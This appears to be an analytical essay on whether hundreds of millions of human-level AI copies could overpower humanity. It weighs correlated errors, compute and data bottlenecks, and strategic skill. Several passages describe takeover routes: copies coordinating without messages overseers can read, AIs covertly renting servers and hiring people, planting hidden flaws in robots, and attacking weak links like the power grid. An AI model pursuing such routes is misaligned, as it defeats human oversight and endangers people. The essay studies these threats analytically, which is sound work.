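Trammell argues that even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were Einstein's equal, they would share the same biases, and a team of a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He regards the similarity of today's copies as a severe but temporary limitation. Artificial neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, so he expects further training, including learning on the job, to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams.

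The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The new wordings clearly increased the variety of the text. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance.

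Giving copies different personalities seems to help little on exam questions, because telling a copy that it is a sceptic doesn't give it knowledge the others lack. Li and colleagues gave each copy in their discussions its own personality, beliefs and area of expertise. Removing these changed the scores but not the inverted U in accuracy.

Giving the copies different information should help more. If one copy has read an opponent's financial records and another has spent a week testing its software, each can correct mistakes the other would have missed. Conversation can undo some of this benefit. Li and colleagues describe work by Shehata and Li (2026) in which agents gave up their own correct answers to agree with the group. Copies that vote before they talk therefore keep more of their independence, as human jurors would.

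A group could also combine several models. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.3 between copies of one model and 0.1 between different models. A large number of copies of one model is then equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges. Dividing the copies equally among ten models raises this to 8.3, and no number of models can raise it above 10. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and the rest depends on how different the models really are.

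The results on multiple-choice questions are discouraging because the more accurate models made the most similar mistakes. But their developers were competing to do well on similar tests, not trying to make their models differ from others. A developer who set out to train a varied team of models might do much better. Trammell's prediction is therefore reasonable, though nobody has yet shown that such training works without making the individual models less capable.

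### Checks that don't share the blind spot

Tools provide a different kind of independence. A compiler or proof checker doesn't learn from the text that trained the model, so it shouldn't share the model's tendency to accept certain bad arguments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found while working with Claude and announced in November 2026. Other mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude's judgment, or a vote among copies of Claude, because they verified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean with several different proof checkers. An invalid step could have survived only if every checker had a bug that let it through.

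A proof checker tests a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where hundreds of agents work on open problems and Lean checks their proofs. Some of the proofs were valid but answered a question that somebody had mistranslated into Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen, who led the team that found the mismatch, thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem. If copies of one AI write both the proof and the statement to be proved, they may all misread the question in the same way.

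Tools could still solve much of the problem in some parts of a conflict. AIs looking for a security hole can try an attack on their own copy of the software and keep whatever works. Carlini's 16 agents, which all ran into the same bug while building a compiler, made progress again once they could compare their results with those of an established compiler. But the AIs have no tool for checking in advance how a government will respond to an ultimatum or whether a human ally will betray them. They have to rely on judgment for such questions, and a million copies may do no better than a few independent judges.

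### An opponent who looks for the weakness

Being alike also has advantages in a conflict. Readers of Holden Karnofsky's essay asked how AIs could come to trust each other. One obvious answer is that copies with the same weights could each predict what another would do by asking what it would do itself. Two copies might even choose the same plan without exchanging a message that their overseers could read. Training copies to think differently might improve their judgment, but it would make it harder for them to trust each other and could also change their goals.

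But an opponent can use the same predictability. Anyone with a copy of the model can question it privately thousands of times and learn how the other copies are likely to behave. The company that trained the AIs would usually have a copy.

If copies misjudge one situation in a thousand, and situations arise by chance, they will be wrong about once in every thousand decisions. But an opponent who discovers that situation can create it repeatedly. Suppose that each of a million AIs falls for one of a thousand kinds of forged message. An opponent who finds one kind that works can fool about a thousand of the AIs if their weaknesses are spread evenly, but all million if they have the same weakness.

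Having the copies check each other helps much less than having independent reviewers do it. If a forgery has a 1% chance of fooling each of ten independent reviewers, the chance that it fools all ten is one in 10^20. If the reviewers are identical and have read the same material, the chance is still 1%. An opponent who can practise on a private copy will send only forgeries that have already fooled it.

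In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Human amateurs could easily beat these programs, but the programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into a particular kind of blunder. A skilled human could learn to do the same without a computer's help. A thousand copies of KataGo voting on each move would presumably make the same blunder.

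Copies that share weights may still react differently to the same trick if they have different information. People also share weaknesses, which fraudsters exploit and which AIs could look for by practising on simulated people. The AIs could also recover faster than a human organisation, because once one copy recognised a trick, it could warn all the others within minutes, whereas people still fall for frauds that have been public knowledge for decades. But a copy would have to recognise the trick first, and if they all had the same blind spot, the warning might have to come from elsewhere.

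## Scarce compute, data and physical inputs

A group of AIs could be well organised, quick and varied in its thinking and still run short of resources. Every copy needs chips to run on, and the group's achievements also depend on the experiments it can run, the facts it can find out and the equipment it controls.

### How many copies the hardware could run

Holden Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a single division, which he gives in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10^30 operations, meaning basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers, and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. So the computing power used for training could run one copy for

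10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 320 million years of work, or 320 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky rounded it to 300 million. If the training took four months, the same computers could run nearly a billion copies at once.

An error in either assumption changes the number of copies by the same factor. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in Ajeya Cotra's report. At the central estimate, the same total computing power would run only 32 million copies for a year. But the report's central forecast also puts human-level AI later, and Karnofsky expected a later date to mean a larger population.

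The computation needed to run a copy also includes everything it uses to do a person's work. Current models often reach good answers by writing long chains of reasoning, trying several approaches and checking the results. If a copy needs 100 times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed to keep up with one skilled person, the 320 million copies become 3.2 million. If it needs 1,000 times as much, they become 320,000. With diminishing returns, output falls by less than the number of copies, because the lost copies would have added the least. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold cut in the number of copies reduces their output only tenfold.

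AI companies seldom disclose the training compute or size of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat the division exactly for a current system. Suppose training takes 10^27 operations and the model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. At 50 tokens per second, close to the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, one copy needs about 10^13 operations per second, so the computation used for training could run about 3 million copies for a year. If the training compute and the parameter count could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the number of copies could be anywhere from 30,000 to 300 million.

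Prices give a rough estimate of what it costs to run a copy. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second all year produces about 1.6 billion tokens. These would cost about $16,000 at GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million, though output tokens usually cost more. Astra's first attempts at the Erdős conjectures cost about $300 each and had a 72-hour limit. That is at least $4 an hour, or about $36,000 for a year of continuous work.

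At $36,000 each, 300 million copies would cost about $11 trillion a year. Many skilled people earn more than $36,000, so customers would pay that much for copies that could replace them. But anyone who tried to rent hardware for hundreds of millions of copies would be bidding against every other user of AI chips, which would push prices well above today's.

### How a fixed input limits output

A chip that runs a copy can't run an experiment at the same time, and the copies may need experiments to make progress. Economists describe such situations with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and human effort. Let L be the amount of labor and K the amount of some input that stays fixed. If both start at 1 and count equally, output is

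Y = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are both −1. With K fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1 + 1/L). Increasing L from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to about 1.8, and increasing it to a million raises output to just under 2. Output never reaches 2, because 1/L is always positive.

For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32 when σ is 5/6. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL), and output can grow without limit.

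| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 10/11 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

Small differences in σ matter little for a tenfold increase in labor but a great deal for a millionfold one. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to each input. At σ = 5/6, lowering the fixed input's weight from ½ to ¼ raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024. Any estimate of the ceiling therefore depends on an assumption about how much each input contributes today.

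L in this formula is effective labor, so the penalty for crowding adds to the limit from scarce inputs. Under the power law with λ at 0.7, a million copies provide the effective labor of about 15,800. With σ at 5/6, that much labor raises output by a factor of only 16.

Unlike the power law, a ceiling of this kind supports the strong form of the objection. The objector still has to show that σ is below 1 for the work in question and that the AIs can't get more of the scarce input.

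### Experiments in AI research

AI research is especially constrained because the researchers and their experiments would use the same chips. Suppose a company uses half its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments. If it raises the researchers' share to 90%, labor rises to 1.8 times its old level and experiments fall to a fifth of theirs. Research output falls to 36% of its old level if σ is 0.5, 60% if σ is 1, and 80% if σ is 2. Karnofsky's division gives every chip to the copies, so a population of that size would have no chips left for AI experiments unless it got more.

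*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers and leaves how chips are divided among uses to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as one of several inputs that might hold back progress, along with human labor, data, and the computing power used to train and run models.

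Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their data covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, for a total of 27 company-years. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and a company increases its compute per employee by more than 10%, it is replacing labor with compute, and σ is above 1. If the increase is smaller than 10%, σ is below 1.

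Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at 2.58. This would mean that compute and labor replace each other easily and that a fixed supply of compute does not cap progress. They also tried a version in which the scarce input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. As models grow, each such experiment needs more compute. In this version, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

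The same spending can support both conclusions because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if it could take over work from people. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it.

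Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, split its spending between research and training in the one-to-three ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also filled in many missing wages from job advertisements and guessed which chips each company was using. Their headcounts include staff who do no research.

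The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When the researchers used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but only an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on how much labor alone can speed up research. At 0.89, with equal weights, unlimited labor could speed up research by at most about 325 times. The margin of error includes 1, so this version doesn't establish whether there is a ceiling.

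### Replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that scarce compute could stop one early, citing a study of American factories that put σ at about 0.7. With equal weights, that would let unlimited AI labor speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply maximum speeds of 2 to 100 times the present one.

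He points out that these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while a large population of AIs would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling but not to expect a higher one, since substituting labor for capital could also become harder as labor grows more plentiful.

Davidson also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Human companies may need years for this, but he thinks fast AIs might do it in days or weeks. They could think of new methods that quickly, but finding out which ones work would take experiments, so the supply of chips might still limit how fast they adapt.

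His strongest reply is that progress depends on the number of experiments, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the chips can test it twice as often. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. If so, Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant number of experiments is probably wrong, and so is a σ of zero. But companies also hired many more researchers in those years. If σ were 0.7, the extra researchers could have made up for some of the lost experiments, so a moderate bottleneck is still possible.

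A strong compute bottleneck is harder to reconcile with history. If σ is low, the ten-million-fold growth in computing power that Greenblatt and Lifland pointed to should by now have left labor so scarce that more chips are nearly worthless, yet companies still compete for both labor and chips.

Two of Davidson's other replies are less useful to someone arguing only from the number of copies. He says that economists' estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. But human-level copies are by definition not much smarter than skilled people, and the economists' estimates already describe the effect of adding more of them, so only the point about speed applies.

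Davidson also finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because researchers with unlimited labor could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, learn from smaller models and optimise every piece of software. He is imagining trillions of superintelligent researchers, though, and says a sceptic could accept the low figure. His list still shows that AI research has more ways of saving on its scarce input than a factory does, and AIs need only one route to better software that uses little compute.

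Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 5/6 and 1, so the bottleneck would matter little early on and a great deal later. The table is consistent with this for a tenfold increase in labor, where the two values give 2.8 and 3.2, but the difference is already large for a thousandfold increase, where they give 10 and 32. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40%, defining this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

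### Research that needs more than thought

Most research depends on more than chips. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same kind of model to every field. He divides research into tasks and lets a laboratory spend its budget however it likes. Progress then depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how well it does them and how easily one task can substitute for another. His main example corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

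About a third of research spending goes on things other than labor. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would be 2.25 times as fast. This is the product of two factors of 1.5. One comes from removing a third of the bottleneck, and the other from the budget, because the laboratory would no longer have to pay for the machine tasks and could spend the money on people. If AI did this for only half of the machine tasks, and the rest depended on things like microscopes and buildings, research would speed up by only 44%.

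Research speeds up much more when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If AI became infinitely productive and took over a quarter of those tasks, research would be 4 times as fast. Taking over half would make it 9 times as fast, and 90% would make it 225 times as fast. In this model, running more copies increases output only on tasks that AIs can already do, so beyond some point the range of an AI's abilities matters far more than the number of copies.

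Human-level AI could by definition do almost all the work in pure mathematics or software design, so these fields might speed up enormously. Jones expects a much smaller speedup in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work. Even in those fields, AIs could take over the planning and analysis, which may be most of what researchers now do. Nobody has measured the share of work that AIs couldn't do well enough to say whether a typical field would speed up 4 times or 200 times.

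The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. However, the study compared teams of people with different abilities and did not vary their equipment. Jones, an economist, adds that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

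### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Jones is Charles Jones, whose growth model is the source of the power law. They call the tasks that limit output weak links, and set σ between tasks at 0.3 in their preliminary figures. Among other evidence, they note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of U.S. private business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

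They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks, and assume that these tasks make up a third of the economy. Total output would rise by a little under 20% if σ were 0.3 and by 50% if σ were 0.5, and it would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

This casts doubt on Karnofsky's "virtual economy". When σ is below 1, a service that becomes very plentiful also becomes very cheap. With σ at 0.5, ten times as much cognitive work would increase total output by 43%, but the share of income paid for that work would fall from a third to about 5%, so the workers would earn much less in total. Hundreds of millions of copies competing to sell the same skills could therefore be very useful to their customers without becoming rich. They could avoid this by limiting how much they sold, or by starting their own businesses and owning the scarce factories and land. Both would take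 coordination, and buying factories would take capital that they would have to earn while wages were still high.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation eventually removes weak links, though slowly. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry and could eventually do every task, growth would become explosive by about 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises this work for placing automation too late, and expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. All of them agree that the remaining human tasks hold output back, but they disagree about how long those tasks will remain.

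### Data that somebody has to gather

Benjamin Jones takes his central question from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a very capable AI working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He asked how much additional intelligence would help with a given task, and what else would limit progress. He listed the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. He was still optimistic, because he thought intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits over time.

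His geniuses are far more capable than human-level AI as defined here, so whatever limits them should limit ordinary copies at least as much. The need for data is the hardest of the five to get around by adding copies, but AIs can work out an answer without new data when it follows from what they already know. A Go program can learn by playing against itself because it has the complete rules. Copies can also invent mathematical problems and check the proofs, or use known physics to simulate a bridge.

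Other facts don't follow from anything the AIs know. Suppose a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000. Researchers would have to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. A million copies of an AI analysing the results would need as many patients as one copy. They might predict the harm from the drug's chemistry instead, but only if someone had already gathered enough data on similar drugs.

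AIs can also learn to do more with the data they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research finding that most improvements in AI algorithms make data go further, so data may not become a bottleneck for AI progress. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a different mechanism, in which using machines for a task produces data about it. When tasks in this model depend on each other strongly enough, investment flows towards those with the least data, and automation eventually reaches all of them.

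That is plausible for driving lorries or running warehouses, where companies can collect data every day, but much less plausible for the decisions that would matter most in a conflict. A group of AIs can't repeatedly attempt a takeover to learn how governments react.

Having many AI copies does help with gathering information that already exists. A million copies could read a million sets of company records, probe a million computer systems or talk to a million people at once. Copies deployed throughout the economy would see much of this information through their work. They would still lack anything that nobody had written down or connected to a network, and they would have trouble telling real information from false information an opponent had planted.

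### Buying and building

Physical inputs also vary in how easily AIs could get them. Some already exist, and their owners will rent or sell them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that AIs could rent servers through human allies or by posing as ordinary customers, signing contracts digitally and paying by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. AIs could also hire people, most of whom would not need to know who was employing them. Hiring a million people for a year at $50,000 each would cost $50 billion, which the biggest companies could afford.

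Money helps much less when supply is fixed in the short term. The AIs couldn't buy more advanced chips this year than the world's factories can make, however much they offered. They could get a larger share only by outbidding other customers, who would notice.

Building new physical inputs takes time as well as money. Suppose the AIs have 1,000 robots that can double in number every six months. Reaching a million takes ten doublings, or five years, and extra copies of the AIs help only if they can find a way to shorten the doubling time. During those years the robots would need materials and electricity, and the AIs would have to protect or hide the site.

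Karnofsky answers that people would do most of the building because it is profitable. By the time of a conflict, AIs might already be operating many of the world's cars, robots and military drones. They might also have helped to design robots with hidden flaws that let the AIs take control later. If he is right, physical scarcity matters much less, because the AIs would take over equipment that others had paid for. The objection is stronger against a takeover that comes soon after the first human-level AI, before people have built this equipment.

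Until then, humans would own nearly all the factories, laboratories and power stations, so scarcity, unlike limits that affect both sides alike, would hold back the AIs more than humans. Suppose the AIs had 100 times as much effective labor as humanity but only a tenth as much equipment. With equal weights on labor and equipment, they would produce a fifth as much as humanity if σ were 0.5, about the same if it were 5/6, and about three times as much if it were 1. Nobody has measured σ for such a contest.

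These figures concern production, but an attacker may only need to destroy. Charles Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks. If an economy needs every one of certain parts to function, breaking one does enormous damage. His examples are hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. AIs could cause such damage with far less equipment than they would need to match human industry. But they depend on some of the same parts. If they brought down the electricity grid before they had their own power supply, they would shut down the servers they were running on.

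## Whether numbers can replace strategic skill

AIs with plenty of chips, money and equipment would still need a good plan for using them. Arbital's example of a company playing Go suggests that adding people helps little with planning, because the company would play only about as well as its best player. But strategists do several kinds of work, and some kinds are much easier to divide among many workers than others.

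### The parts of a strategy

Suppose a company wants to take a market from a larger rival. It has to gather information, think of plans, predict how the rival would respond to each, choose one and carry it out.

Gathering information is the easiest part of the work to divide, because each analyst can read different documents. Connecting the facts is harder to divide. One analyst may learn that the rival's main lender is in trouble, and another that the rival must renew its factory lease in March. Someone who knew both facts would see when to act, but neither analyst would. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to check, so the company needs people who can tell which facts belong together.

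Thinking of possible plans also divides well, provided the workers don't all have the same ideas. Predicting responses divides less well. If each side has 20 reasonable options at every turn, the next four turns could go 160,000 ways and the next six 64 million. Separate workers can examine separate branches, but each has to judge how the rival thinks, and copies of one AI may all misjudge it in the same way. The rival's managers will also change their behaviour once they notice that something is blocking them.

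Choosing one plan is the hardest part to divide. Suppose three planners agree that the company should cut prices only if the rival is short of cash and the suppliers will cooperate. One planner believes both things, another believes only that the rival is short of cash, and the third believes only that the suppliers will cooperate. If they vote on the plan, it loses two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both conditions pass two to one and the company cuts prices. Each planner is consistent, but the group's decision depends on which vote they hold, so someone has to consider the plan as a whole.

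Proposing more plans can make up for poor judgment in choosing among them, but it takes an enormous number. Suppose planners work independently and the quality of their plans follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten plans is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of a thousand is 3.2 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. A perfect judge would always pick the best plan. A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality would gain only half as much, and so would do about as well with a thousand plans as a perfect judge would with ten. With a million plans, this judge would gain only 2.4 standard deviations, slightly less than a perfect judge would gain from a hundred.

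Carrying out the plan mostly consists of separate jobs, so it is easy to divide among many workers until something unexpected happens. Then somebody has to choose again, often in a hurry.

### One champion against a crowd

Two chess matches tested whether a crowd could choose a coherent line of play as well as a champion. Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd in 1996. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries on a Microsoft website. The crowd had 18 hours to vote on each turn and played the move with the most votes. Because Karpov had won so easily, Microsoft recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves. Voters could also discuss the game on a forum, read analysis by Russian grandmasters and use chess programs. Kasparov consulted two advisers and read the crowd's forum. He won after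 four months and 62 moves, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

The crowd became better organised when one of its official advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, began keeping a record of every line of play that people had examined. This reduced duplicated work, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including two on which the other three advisers all preferred something else. Thousands of people could explore different possibilities, but the crowd relied on one person to combine what they found.

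Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, blames the defeat on voters who rejected the best advice at a key moment. But endgame databases, which give the result of perfect play once few pieces remain, show that the crowd could still have drawn after it rejected Krush's advice on move 51. It made the losing mistake on move 54, when it followed her advice instead of another adviser's, which would have kept the draw. A group that depends on one coordinator is also exposed to that person's mistakes.

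In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played a similar match on Chess.com against some 143,000 opponents, who held him to a draw over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). According to Chess.com's *Announcing* (2025), the crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move, and coaches could give advice in the comments below the board. The announcement set no rule about chess programs. The game used Freestyle Chess, in which the pieces start in a partly random arrangement, so neither side could rely on memorised openings.

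Far fewer people voted on a typical move than the total number of players suggests. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 508,000 votes were cast over 32 moves, which is about 16,000 per move and fewer than four per player. On the fifth move, a blunder that would have lost a piece received 35% of the vote and fell 700 votes short of winning. Dane Mattson, one of the five coaches, writing as Fischwitsch, describes in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* how the crowd avoided such mistakes. He encouraged players to agree on which moves to avoid before they looked for good ones. The players also worked out replies to Carlsen's likely moves in advance, so that a sensible choice could gather early votes and attract more.

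The crowd did not always need its coaches. On move 12, it made a pawn move that they had warned against for most of the game, and Fischwitsch called the decision tragic. Carlsen also thought it was a mistake at first and was pleased, but then realised that the move was good and that he had missed the idea behind it. The crowd may have understood the position better than its coaches, or it may have been lucky.

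Neither match isolates the effect of numbers. Both crowds had expert advisers, and any voter could have run a chess program. In 2025, one voter with an ordinary laptop could have found better moves than Carlsen or the other 143,000 players. The champions, rules and starting positions also differed. Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of nearly 70,000 in 2024, so the biggest of the three crowds did get the best result, but three games against three champions can't establish a trend. A proper test would give crowds of ten, a thousand and 100,000 equally skilled players the same time to think, without advisers or programs, and have each crowd play many games.

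### Combining forecasts

Forecasts are easier to combine than chess moves because a group can average them. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Researchers often score such forecasts by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, so a lower score is better. These three score 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of about 0.097. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. In general,

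error of the average forecast = average error − variance of the forecasts

The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the members score on average, and it gains more when they disagree more. Copies that give identical forecasts gain nothing from averaging. The group can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, but over many questions it may beat every individual if different members do best on different questions.

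Averaging can also waste information. Suppose three analysts start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds an independent clue that alone would raise it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, to get about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. A group can correct for this by moving its average further from 50%. If all three analysts had found the same clue, though, 70% would already be right and the correction would make the forecast worse.

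The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies from 2011. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat the combined forecasts of a control group by about 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. The project gave more weight to people with good records and put its best forecasters, about the top 2%, into teams, where they became more accurate than they had been alone. Choosing which people to combine added a great deal to the benefit of combining them.

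A group of AIs could use the same methods to predict how a government would respond to a particular move. They would still have to decide which moves to ask about and how to fit the answers into one plan.

### Insights that no number of lesser minds could reach

In a stronger version of the objection, some insights are out of reach for any number of lesser minds in the time available, because reaching them may require one person to know many facts at once. A person who had memorised and understood the entire internet might see connections that no group of specialists would find, since no specialist would know all the relevant facts.

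The usual reply is that human institutions routinely do what no individual can. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that individual intelligence has not limited human achievement since people developed language. They estimate that since the scientific revolution, people have increased economic output about 10,000-fold and the distances they can measure a trillion-fold, with much the same brains. Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he could build on more work by other people. Barak and Edelman compare this to computing, where enough very simple parts can carry out any computation.

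Both examples leave out the time limit. Nearly 19 centuries passed between Archimedes and Newton, and many discoveries in between depended on earlier ones. Simple parts can eventually carry out any computation, but may take far too long. The reply is therefore convincing against the claim that ordinary minds could never reach an insight, but much weaker against the claim that they couldn't reach it within a year.

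Some models of AI progress convert ability into an equivalent number of workers, which assumes that numbers can replace skill. Suppose an improvement in ability speeds up research 1.5 times, and tripling the number of researchers would do the same. This corresponds to a parallel exponent of about 0.37. If the same exponent applies to larger speedups, a researcher who could speed up the field tenfold is equivalent to about 500 ordinary ones, and one who could speed it up a hundredfold is equivalent to about 260,000. But if adding ordinary researchers could never speed up the field more than fivefold, no number of them would equal either researcher.

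An objector can use that ceiling against Holden Karnofsky, since it means hundreds of millions of ordinary copies might not match one much better strategist. But if numbers can't replace quality, eight billion humans couldn't match a qualitatively superior AI either. The more strongly someone believes that numbers are a poor substitute for ability, the more they should worry about an AI that is even somewhat more capable than the best people.

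### Planning far ahead

Barak and Edelman argue that being smarter helps less with long-term strategy than with most other work. Better weather models give much better forecasts for the next few days, but their advantage over simple averages shrinks at longer ranges and eventually disappears. The future of a company or country depends on many unpredictable people, so a brilliant strategist may predict the distant future only slightly better than a competent one. They conclude that AI would be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive.

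They also argue that AIs with long-term goals would have to compete against humans who have their own AI tools. These tools could do short-term work whose results people can check, such as writing software or designing a bridge. In their main thought experiment, a company run entirely by AI competes with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. They expect the AI executive to have little or no advantage.

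On the Swedish army's cognitive tests, men who became doctors had scored 7.4 on average, compared with 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.7 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees. Those executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. This suggests that companies don't choose leaders mainly for their test scores, but it is weak evidence that much greater intelligence would be of little use to them. In the same data, the scores of company heads rose with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest companies to 6.7 at the largest.

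Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train AIs to plan far ahead. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. An AI training on plans that long would rarely get a reward to learn from. Agents have since become capable of much longer work, such as the week-long programming project at Cursor. But programmers can test code as they go, so this is only modest evidence about plans whose results take years to appear.

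A strategist may not need to see far ahead, however. Suppose one side can't predict anything beyond the next month but gains 5% on its opponent every month. After five years, its strength relative to its opponent will have grown almost 19-fold. One reader of the essay added that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that every plan fails. That asks too much of them, since they claim only that AI has no large advantage. But an AI that can discard bad plans with little effort does have more chances to find a good one.

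If Barak and Edelman are right, numbers also matter more. Once extra skill stops helping, a competent strategist can do about as well as a brilliant one, and the contest depends more on information, resources and execution. Hundreds of millions of human-level copies could be very strong in all three. An objector therefore can't easily combine this argument with the claim that ordinary copies would lose because they lack strategic genius.

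### Persuasion and forecasting in 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve at some tasks, because the outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be.

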